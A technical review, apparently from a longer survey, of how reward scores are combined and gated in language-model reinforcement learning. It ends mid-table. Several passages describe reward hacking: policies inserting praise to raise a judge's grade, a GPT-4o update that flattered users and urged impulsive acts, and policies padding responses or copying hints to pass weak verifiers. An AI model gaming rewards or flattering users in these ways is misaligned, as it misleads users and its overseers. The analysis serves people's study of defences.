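GDPO should handle this case better, because its last step divides by the spread of the whole batch. In the same group, the fast failures would have an advantage of only 0.1 before batch scaling, while programs that pass on other prompts would have much larger ones. Li and colleagues tested separate normalisation only with equal weights and without the batch step, so their results don't establish how much a small weight would help under GDPO.

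Their second rewards were artificial and deliberately easy to earn. A preference score may do less damage because it is harder to satisfy than a time limit and often favours correct code. But if a policy can learn a confident, well-formatted style faster than it can learn to write working code, adding the scores creates the same incentive to pursue the easier reward.

### AutoRule: a reward model plus a list of rules

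Sums can also work well. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, added a judge model's verdicts to a preference score. They first asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain why one response was better than another in 256 comparisons. From its reasoning they extracted general rules, such as asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and merged the duplicates. During training, a small judge model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, decided whether each response satisfied each rule. If $q$ is the share of rules satisfied and $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference score, the reward before the KL penalty was

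$$r_{\text{RM}} + 10\,q - 7.5$$

Wang and Xiong chose these numbers to bring the rule reward to about the same size as the preference score. Under GRPO only the 10 matters, and it makes satisfying another tenth of the rules worth one preference point. They also sampled only two responses per prompt, so the sum only decides which response wins, and the size of the gap has no effect under GRPO. If C's preference score were one point higher than B's, but B satisfied 80% of the rules and C 60%, B would win by one point.

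Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B this way and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its length-corrected win rate was 21.6%, against 15.1% for GRPO with the reward model alone and 16.8% for the best version tuned to control length. The gain on the test portion of the training dataset was much smaller, at 77.2% versus 75.9% for the reward model alone.

The rules may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and Xiong also told the judge to count a rule as satisfied only if the response was concise. Without that instruction or the rescaling, the AlpacaEval win rate was 14.5%, slightly lower than with the reward model alone, so simply adding the share of rules satisfied did not help on this measure. The experiments don't clearly separate the effects of rescaling and asking for brevity.

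Wang and Xiong also trained for two passes through the data to look for reward hacking. Win rates on the training dataset's test portion began to fall after step 52 with the reward model alone, but held steady with both AutoRule and the length-controlled version. AutoRule stayed about 5 points ahead of the length-controlled version on AlpacaEval. Each of these checks used only 128 examples. The rules and the reward model both came from the same dataset of comparisons, so adding their scores may not correct biases in that data.

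### Qwen-AgentWorld: nine parts judge, one part rule

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a judge model with fixed checks. The policy learns to simulate the software that an agent uses, for example by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. A judge model grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, for a total between 5 and 25. Some of the training data comes with a program that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1.

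If those are the weights in a sum, passing the check adds 2.5 points. A prediction that fails the check but gets 20 from the judge then scores higher than one that passes but gets 17, by 18 to 17.8.

The check still has more influence than the 9 to 1 weighting suggests. Both scores have a maximum of 25, but the check gives only 0 or 25. If half the predictions in a group pass, the check's scores have a standard deviation of 12.5, or 1.25 after weighting. If the judge's scores in that group have a standard deviation of 2, or 1.8 after weighting, the ratio of the judge's influence to the check's is closer to 3 to 2.

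The Qwen team included the check partly to limit reward hacking. The policy had learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as remarks that an operation had succeeded with every field correct, because the judge gave such text higher grades. The team also narrowed what the judge could reward and removed the policy's reasoning from the judge's input.

The largest model's score on the team's own benchmark rose from 54.7 to 58.7, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. That gain includes any effect of two earlier training stages as well as reinforcement learning. The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, while with two other designs the model learned slowly or hardly at all. The experiment shows that a 9-to-1 mix can work, but not how much the check contributes, because the team gives no result for the judge without it.

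### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a new reward can reduce an old one's influence on the total, even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a response's reward is a single score, and a developer adds a second, uncorrelated score with the same weight and standard deviation. The correlation between the first score and the total falls from 1 to 0.71. If the second score has twice the standard deviation of the first, the correlation falls to 0.45.

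OpenAI suspects that something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, fully released on April 25, 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

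OpenAI states that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that this probably made the shift worse. In its account, OpenAI does not say what the primary signal was, how it weighted or combined its rewards, or whether it retrained the model without the new signal. The case is consistent with one signal diluting another in a sum, but it does not prove that this was the cause.

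Adding the scores could easily let the user-rating reward override the primary reward. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job and open a café that cannot cover its rent. If the primary reward scores the honest answer 1 point above the flattering one, and the user-rating reward scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher, the flattering answer's total is half a point higher, even though the primary reward ranks the two answers correctly.

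OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, so this trial probably judged the update partly by the same kind of feedback that training had rewarded.

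## Letting correctness decide first

A *correctness gate* uses the preference score only to rank responses with the same verifier result, so a function that passes its tests always beats one that fails, however polished the failing one is. Adding the two scores together doesn't guarantee this. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), adding a programmed check of explicit constraints to rubric and overall-quality scores reduced how often the reward contradicted the check from 14.8% of cases to 3.1%, whereas a gate reduces it to zero by design.

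### Squeezing the learned score into a band

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced a gate called HERO. It splits a group by verifier result and squeezes the learned scores in each part into a narrow band. For a response with learned score $s_i$, let

$$u_i = \frac{s_i - \min s}{\max s - \min s}$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the responses with the same verifier result. With a band setting of $\delta$, the reward is

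$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta + 2\delta u_i & \text{if the response passes}\\ -\delta + 2\delta u_i & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, passing responses receive a reward between 0.95 and 1.05, and failing ones between -0.05 and 0.05. Of the median functions, B receives 1.05, A 0.95, C 0.05 and D -0.05. Their GRPO advantages are 1.09, 0.90, -0.90 and -1.09, so training reinforces both working functions, favours the one with an explanation and discourages the broken ones.

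The bands discard the size of the gaps between learned scores. B earns 0.1 more than A whether its learned score is 1 point higher or only 0.01 points higher. A response alone in its band earns the band's lowest value, because a tiny constant in the denominator makes $u_i$ zero.

HERO also gives each prompt a weight, which is larger when the learned scores in its group vary more. The formula multiplies every reward in the group by this weight, but GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the group's standard deviation. The weight can affect training only if the developer applies it after that division or leaves the division out. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that they apply the weight after dividing.

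### Using ranks instead of scores

The other version of the gate builds on group ordinal policy optimisation (GOPO), which Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, designed for preference scores alone. GOPO sorts the $G$ responses in a group by score and spaces their advantages evenly from 2 to -2. The response with rank $\rho_i$ receives

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The argument for using ranks is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the gaps between them. For the median functions, GOPO gives 2 to C, 0.67 to B, -0.67 to A and -2 to D.

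Choi and colleagues used GOPO to train Qwen3 models on summaries, chat and instruction following with general reward models. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO policy's summaries beat GRPO's in 52% to 61% of comparisons at matching training steps, and its chat responses won 46% to 59%. GOPO typically reached GRPO's final preference score in about half as many steps. Part of that speed may come from larger updates, because the mean square of GOPO's advantages is 1.71 times that of GRPO's in a group of eight. A higher learning rate might give GRPO some of the same speedup.

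G3PO, from Pronesti and colleagues, uses the same formula but sorts by verifier result first and by learned score second. B now receives 2, A 0.67, C -0.67 and D -2. Responses with identical results and scores share their average rank.

The two gates behave differently when passes are rare. If one response in a group of eight passes, G3PO gives it an advantage of 2 and gives the best three failures 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29, so training reinforces three wrong responses. HERO gives the passing response about 2.6 and every failure a negative advantage, between about -0.2 and -0.5 if their scores are evenly spread. G3PO guarantees that a correct response gets a higher advantage than an incorrect one, but that advantage can still be negative. When seven of the eight pass, three correct responses get negative advantages, so training discourages them.

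G3PO's ranks cap the advantage. In a group of 64, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of 7.94, while G3PO never gives more than 2.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

In both gates, the verifier alone decides correctness, so its errors matter more than they would in a sum. Tao and colleagues measured the errors of several mathematical answer checkers on 750 responses from three language models to 250 questions from HardVerify-Math. These questions are difficult or have answers in awkward formats, so error rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

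In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepted.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule from the training library verl | 97.5% | 10.1% |
| More flexible rule from verl | 100.0% | 68.4% |
| Math-Verify library | 96.1% | 38.6% |
| Small language model trained to check answers | 89.3% | 49.5% |
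| AceMath-7B reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 67.7% | 91.7% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 78.5% | 62.4% |

The rules seldom accepted a wrong answer but often rejected a right one. The strict rule rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the response put it in a box. The Math-Verify library rejected a correct list of integers that the response had split between two boxes. The best rule still rejected almost a third of the correct answers. At its lower threshold, the reward model accepted most correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

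Test suites for code also sometimes reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. The next table shows the advantages of the median functions when the tests are right, when they wrongly reject B, and when they wrongly accept C.

| Gate and test results | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO, tests right | 0.90 | 1.09 | -0.90 | -1.09 |
| HERO, tests reject B | 1.72 | -0.53 | -0.48 | -0.72 |
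| HERO, tests accept C | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 | -1.73 |
| G3PO, tests right | 0.67 | 2.00 | -0.67 | -2.00 |
| G3PO, tests reject B | 2.00 | -0.67 | 0.67 | -2.00 |
| G3PO, tests accept C | -0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | -2.00 |

If the tests wrongly reject B, C outranks it under both gates, because both functions count as failures and C has the higher preference score. HERO discourages the two almost equally, while G3PO reinforces C, which is broken, and discourages B, which works. Adding the scores with equal weights would give B an advantage of 0.39 and C a larger one of 0.91.

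If the tests wrongly accept C, both gates rank it first. That is worse than using the tests alone, which would give A, B and C the same advantage. A gate therefore needs tests that reject the kind of failure the reward model scores highly.

If a correct answer is wrongly rejected, a learned score that recognises correct answers can partly repair the error by ranking that answer above the real failures. To test how well the reward model AceMath-7B recognises correct answers, Tao and colleagues took responses from one training step and measured the probability that it scored an accepted response above a rejected one in the same group. The median over groups was 0.92 and the mean 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. In 13.7% of groups, the model did little or no better than guessing.

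### HERO in training

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct responses, then trained it separately on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. The first set contained problems on which a generated answer had passed the checker, the second contained problems on which it had failed, and the third mixed the two. They call the second set "hard to verify", but a problem could also be in that set because the generated answer was wrong.

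The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers a rule can check, and on two whose answers GPT-4o compared with the known solution. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 48.2% and 47.1%.

| Training problems | Easy to check: reward model | Easy to check: rule | Easy to check: HERO | Hard to check: reward model | Hard to check: rule | Hard to check: HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
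| Answer passed | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Answer failed | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO has the highest average in every row, beating the better of its two ingredients by 1.7 to 9.2 points. It also came first in all six averages for a second model, OctoThinker-8B, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The rule alone did badly on problems whose answers it tended to reject, and left the Qwen policy slightly worse on the easy-to-check benchmarks than before reinforcement learning.

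The baseline reward model's scores on all four easy-to-check benchmarks are identical for the failed and mixed training sets, which looks like a copying error.

Some of HERO's advantage over the rule probably comes from recovering correct answers that the rule rejects, which a judge model can also do. Tao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge to compare each answer with the known one. Training with this judge on the mixed set gave 58.0% and 63.3% on the two groups of benchmarks, only 0.8 points below HERO on each. On the problems with accepted answers, HERO led this judge by about 4 points.

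Relying on the reward model alone was risky. On the problems with rejected answers, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and then to almost nothing. The results table gives 79.6% for this training, so it presumably reports the policy from before the collapse.

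### Which parts of HERO helped

Tao and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed, using the problems with accepted answers. In these comparisons, their scores on hard-to-check questions appear to cover only HardVerify-Math. That benchmark has 250 questions, so a score based on one response to each has a standard error of about 3 points.

| Reward | Easy to check | HardVerify-Math |
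|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best weighted sum of rule and reward model | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Adding the reward model's scores to the rule's, with three different weights, barely improved on the rule alone. The comparison may be unfair, because the paper does not mention rescaling the reward model's scores first, and unscaled scores could have outweighed a rule that gives only 0 or 1. The gate accounts for most of HERO's gain, and the prompt weights for less. Using a reward model with about ten times as many parameters made no clear difference.

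Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. When the learned score ranked only the failures, accuracy was 61.4% on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 68.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 59.4% and 62.2% for the alternative, which apparently ranked only the passes. This fits the fact that many of the "failures" were correct answers that the rule-based checker had rejected.

A band setting of 0.05 worked best on problems where the rule was reliable, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on the mixed set.

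### G3PO in training

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifier, which checks final answers by rule, and a *process reward model*, a learned scorer that rates the steps of a solution. Across seven math benchmarks, G3PO averaged 42.1%, compared with 39.5% for the best weighted sum and 37.6% for GDPO. The verifier alone averaged 37.4%, and GOPO with only the process score averaged 37.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the differences.

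They attribute the gain to giving correctness strict priority, but their own formulas make that doubtful. The sums have the form

$$R_i = \alpha v_i + (1-\alpha)\, p_i$$

where $v_i$ is 0 or 1 and the process score $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.8$, correct answers earn at least 0.8 and wrong ones at most 0.2, so this sum is already a gate. Even at $\alpha = 0.5$, a wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one, yet that sum averaged only 37.5%. Since these sums also put correct answers first, the rest of G3PO's lead must come from something else, such as the even spacing of its ranks, the cap on its advantages or luck.

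To test whether the gate limits reward hacking, Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times the normal length and compared G3PO with GRPO on the summed rewards.

| Method and training length | Accuracy | Process score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, normal | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Sum, triple | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO, normal | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO, triple | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

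With both methods, learned scores inflated and responses grew longer. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points with G3PO and by 1.6 points with the sum. The gate reduced the drop in accuracy but did not stop the policy from exploiting the process score, because a correct response can still get a higher reward by being longer or looking more thorough.

In medicine, G3PO raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 62.7% with the verifier alone to 65.2%. It also raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.5% on judging whether clinical trials had design flaws that could bias their results. On 2,242 open-ended medical prompts, Claude Opus 5 gave the G3PO policy trained on multiple-choice questions an average rubric score of 48.1%, against 45.4% for the policy trained with the verifier alone. Pronesti and colleagues did not try sums of the two rewards in medicine, so these results are evidence for adding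 the learned score but not for choosing a gate over a sum.

### When a whole group passes or fails

If every response in a group gets the same verifier result, the learned score decides the whole order. This helps when all the functions work, because the tests alone would give GRPO no training signal. With the gate, GRPO can still reinforce a well-explained function over a terse one.

Letting correctness decide first is dangerous when every function fails. Suppose all four median functions are broken and keep their preference scores of 1, 2, 3 and -2. HERO rescales the scores to between -0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO undoes this when it divides by the standard deviation. The advantages are 0, 0.53, 1.07 and -1.60, the same as they would be without tests, and changing the range doesn't affect them. G3PO gives the most polished of the broken functions an advantage of 2.

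On very hard problems, most groups contain no successful response, so the gated reward in those groups comes entirely from the learned score. A developer can discard those groups or withhold the learned score from failures, but either choice removes the training signal that made the learned score attractive.

### Gates on code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, chose to withhold it. Their reward model gives a score between 0 and 1 to the reasoning that precedes a program. It learned from pairs in which a language model had improved or damaged a piece of reasoning. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the policy's reward is

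$$R_i = v_i + v_i\, p_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the reasoning score. A failing program earns nothing, however good its reasoning looks. If A and B had reasoning scores of 0.73 and 0.88, the advantages would be 0.92 for A, 1.08 for B and -1.00 for both C and D.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct this way. Its average across several coding benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% when the reward came only from tests and formatting. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the model used 23.4% fewer tokens than the policy trained without the reasoning score, so longer reasoning does not explain the gain.

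They compared the gate with two alternatives over the first 500 steps. One added the reasoning score to every response's reward, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score climbed to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. With the gate, the reasoning score and LiveCodeBench performance both improved gradually.

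Plain addition would still have ranked passing programs above equally well-formatted failing ones, because passing the tests was worth 1 and the reasoning score never exceeded 1. Since both rewards put passes and failures in the same order, the harm came from rewarding failures for their reasoning.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) rewarded failed attempts as well as successful ones when training agents to repair software. Each attempt received a learned score between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 1 if the agent's patch passed the tests, so no failure could outscore a pass. Unfinished attempts lost 0.5. The trained policy solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when only the tests supplied the reward. The learned score alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final policy.

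Their scorer learned to predict whether an attempt would pass its tests, so a high score for a failed attempt suggested that it was close to working or that the tests were wrong. Two early scorers were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one was worse at separating successes from failures in general. Training collapsed when that scorer was the only reward, but improved steadily when the other was.

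HERO and SWE-RM both improved when they ranked failed outputs with a score trained to recognise correct work, while ReCode did worse when it rewarded failed outputs with a score for reasoning quality. A plausible rule is to rank failures only with a scorer that can tell which of them are nearly or actually correct. Most general reward models would not meet this standard for code, since the eight tested in HARVE scored the correct program higher in only 25% to 52% of hard comparisons. With such models, it is safer to rank only the outputs that pass. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends using preference rewards for secondary goals such as reasoning quality, and making them conditional on passing the tests where possible.

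### Gates with general preferences

HERO used a mathematical reward model, G3PO used mathematical and medical ones, and the main coding experiments also used specialised scorers. Applying these results to scores learned from general human preferences is therefore an inference. Fan and colleagues did try a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in their gate, but over 500 steps it helped less than their own reward model.

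The closest test is in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to obey instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. When the checks were the only reward, the model sometimes ignored the main request. Asked a mathematics question about a flower shop and told to include certain words, it repeated those words and never answered the question.

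They then added a general preference model, whose score counted only if a response met at least one constraint. Such a response gained 1 point if its preference score was above 7, roughly the model's average, and lost 0.5 otherwise. The table shows the results. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of responses, and the other two benchmarks measure how well responses follow checkable instructions.

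| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Checks only | 21.3 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Checks and gated preference score | 31.6 | 86.1 | 30.0 |

The preference score recovered most of the lost quality, but the policy kept less than half of its gain on IFEval and about a quarter of its gain on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of responses per prompt, so the preference score may not explain the whole change.

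The gate was looser than HERO's or G3PO's. It separated responses that met no constraints from those that met some, but did not ensure that meeting more constraints earned a higher reward. If each constraint is worth 1 point, a well-written response that meets one of two constraints earns 2, while a less polished one that meets both earns 1.5. The fixed threshold is also a problem because preference scores have no common zero point across prompts. When all responses to a prompt score above the threshold of 7, or all score below it, the preference score does not separate responses that meet the same constraints. Giving the bonus only to responses that meet every constraint, and ranking those against each other, would avoid both problems, but Pyatkin and colleagues did not test that version.

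## Calling slow checks only when the fast score is uncertain

Weighted sums and correctness gates need a result from every scorer for every response. This takes a lot of compute if one scorer is a judge model that reasons at length. To use less compute, Xu and colleagues tested *uncertainty routing*, in which a reward model compares all the responses and a judge model evaluates only the comparisons where the reward model is uncertain.

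### From a pair of responses to an advantage

Xu and colleagues trained a pairwise reward model on 6,766 human comparisons, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each pair of responses, it computes a raw score gap $g$ and an uncertainty $u$, and then divides one by the other to get the predicted gap $p$:

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad p=\frac{g}{u}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, $\Sigma$ is a matrix computed from the training pairs, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The product $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$ is small for pairs that resemble many training pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones, so a familiar pair has an uncertainty $u$ close to 1. A raw gap of 3 with an uncertainty of 1.5 becomes a predicted gap of 2. The raw gap and the uncertainty come from a single pass through one model, whereas an ensemble would need several.

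During training, the system handles each prompt as follows.

1. Sample four responses, which form six pairs.
2. Run the reward model on each pair in both orders and average the results.
3. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, keep the predicted gap.
4. If it is above the threshold, ask the judge, DeepSeek-R1, which response is better. Replace the gap with 2 if the first response wins, -2 if the second wins and 0 for a tie.
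5. Average each response's gaps with the other three to get its advantage.

Without a judge, the four median functions have advantages of 0 for A, 1.33 for B, 2.67 for C and -4 for D. Suppose the reward model's predictions are uncertain for C against A and C against B, and the judge finds C's bug when it compares those pairs. The advantages become 1.33 for A, 2.33 for B, 0.33 for C and -4 for D, so the two working functions, A and B, now rank highest. C's advantage is still slightly positive because the judge did not check the large gap that the reward model predicted between C and D.

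### Which uncertainty a judge can reduce

A reward model's uncertainty can be *epistemic*, from too few similar pairs in its training data, or *aleatoric*, from real disagreement among people. More training data or a judge that handles unfamiliar responses better may reduce epistemic uncertainty, but neither can remove disagreement.

The router therefore uses $u$, which measures unfamiliarity, rather than the size of the gap. If annotators are evenly split between functions A and B, for example, the correct gap is 0, and a reward model trained on many such pairs should predict it with low uncertainty. If the developer sent every near-tie to the judge, a verdict for B would change the gap to 2 in B's favor, which is a predicted win rate of 88% for B.

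Epistemic uncertainty is hard to define for a reward model that scores one response at a time. These scores have no shared zero point, so two models can give the same response very different scores and still predict the same result for every comparison. Comparing responses in pairs avoids this problem. Training on ratings of individual responses would also avoid it, but Xu and colleagues note that high-quality ratings are scarcer than comparisons.

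*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) applied the same distinction to a judge model that can call on human experts. The judge predicted how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, and each selection rule then chose a tenth of the pairs for extra human labels. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well, probably because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs.

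Lail also found that a judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. When the judge predicted rolls of weighted dice with no information about the weighting, it reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100. When it was given detailed descriptions, its predictions were almost perfect, but it reported a confidence of 15.

### Results compared with random routing

Xu and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate helps by comparing their router with one that sends the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The table shows accuracy and total scoring time on the 11,943 comparisons in RM-Bench.

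| Pairs sent to judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Time, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Time, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 518 s | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 1,113 s | 70.0% | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 2,200 s | 73.5% | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 3,007 s | 77.1% | 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

With 44% of pairs sent to the judge, routing by uncertainty was 4.8 points more accurate than random routing, but it also took 15% longer (3,007 seconds). The judge apparently takes longer on pairs where the reward model is uncertain. Interpolating between the random routing results gives an accuracy of about 78.5% for the same running time, which cuts the lead to 3.4 points.

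Most of the gain came from subjects where the reward model was weak. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in code, but only from 91.2% to 92.7% in safety, where the reward model was already about as accurate as the judge.

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 general prompts. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are win rates in percent, with the AlpacaEval 2.0 rate corrected for response length. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

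| Training | Pairs sent to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | None | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| Routing by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| Routing by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

The best policy trained with uncertainty routing scored 1.7 points higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without a judge, and 1.3 points higher than the comparable random-routing policy. Each score has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way, so neither difference is convincing on its own. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which makes a small real benefit more likely. But sending 6.4% of pairs to the judge at random gave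 a worse Arena-Hard score than using no judge, which suggests that chance differences between runs are as large as the effect.

The gain may have been small because the training prompts were mostly general, while the judge had helped most with mathematics and code. On RM-Bench's chat questions, routing 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy by only 6 points. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained with the judge on every pair, so it doesn't show how large the gain could have been.

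Training involved about 117,000 pairs. The judge's host allowed 200 requests per minute, so sending every pair would have taken almost ten hours, while sending 18.3% of them would take under two. At that rate, judging pairs takes fewer calls than grading every response once only when groups are small. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, and sending 18.3% of them takes about 22 calls, compared with 16 to grade each response once.

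### When the reward model is confidently wrong

The reward model could easily score C above A with low uncertainty, in which case the system never calls the judge on that pair. The uncertainty measures how unfamiliar a pair is, and comparisons between a polished answer and a terse one are probably common in the training data. A bias that the reward model learned from many examples will therefore tend to come with low uncertainty.

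Suppose the reward model's scores are uncertain only for A and B. The judge correctly ranks B above A, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 2. The advantages are now -0.33 for A, 1.67 for B, 2.67 for C and -4 for D. Training still reinforces the broken C most strongly, and it now discourages A, which works.

The RM-Bench results suggest that confident mistakes are common. After the router had sent 44% of pairs to the judge, sending the rest would have raised average accuracy by another 6.2 points. That works out at about 11 points on the pairs the router had kept back, so the reward model must have been wrong on roughly one in nine of them, or more. (The estimate is rough because the average gives each subject equal weight.)

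A better measure of confidence can catch more mistakes but takes more time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to give a quick verdict and to reason in text only when that verdict is uncertain. The quick verdict is the model's first token, which names the better response. The model goes on to reason if the probabilities of the two verdicts are close and it also gives too much probability to irrelevant tokens. A quick verdict takes 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one takes 27 seconds.

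On 14,632 benchmark comparisons, reasoning could correct 1,523 of the quick verdicts, and the router sent all but 64 of these for reasoning. But it sent 61% of all comparisons, so the average time fell by only 27%. Another 150 of the quick verdicts it accepted were wrong, but reasoning would not have corrected them.

Wu and colleagues tested the scorer on fixed sets of responses and did not use it to train a policy. A policy in training could learn to exploit the fast scorer's confident mistakes, since routing does not send them to the slow checks.

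Disagreement between two judges can also signal that a score is unreliable. When the judges strongly disagree about some responses, *Judging the Judges* (2026) replaces the rewards for those responses with the average reward of the rest. Those responses then have an advantage of zero, so their scores cannot move the policy in either direction. This saves no time, because both judges must score every response, and it doesn't help if both miss C's bug.

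### Random audits

A random audit can catch the reward model's high-confidence mistakes because it doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. Suppose a developer runs the code for a random 5% of high-confidence comparisons. If the reward model has scored a broken function higher in 100 of those comparisons, the chance that the audit misses all of them is 0.6%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why some outside check is necessary. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and may also accept some wrong ones. As with human comparisons, the feedback is the same whether or not such errors exist, so training produces the same responses, updates and logs. A monitor that uses only those logs therefore can't determine whether the verifier has accepted wrong responses.

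By the same reasoning, no remedy that uses only the verifier's feedback is guaranteed to work. If a correct and an incorrect kind of response both pass, an adjustment that makes the incorrect kind rarer would make the correct kind rarer if their roles were reversed. A monitor can still help if it uses knowledge about the task to judge which case is more plausible. A KL penalty or more data from the same verifier doesn't provide that knowledge.

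An audit does, by revealing whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate $\hat h$, the direction in which changing the policy's weights makes accepted errors more likely. Moving the weights the opposite way reduces those errors but may also reduce correct responses. They therefore also estimate $\hat g$, the direction that makes acceptance more likely, and remove the part of $\hat h$ that lies along it:

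$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g^\top \hat h}{\lVert \hat g\rVert^2}\,\hat g$$

Subtracting $v$ from the update leaves the overall acceptance rate roughly unchanged, so if wrong accepted responses become rarer, correct ones must become more common. Moya and colleagues prove that this works when the audits cover every accepted error that the policy might produce and the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards errors. The proof assumes exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

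They then tested the method on the small language model Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong answer whose last pair was right, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The table shows results after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs. The "direct" correction subtracts all of $\hat h$.

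| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
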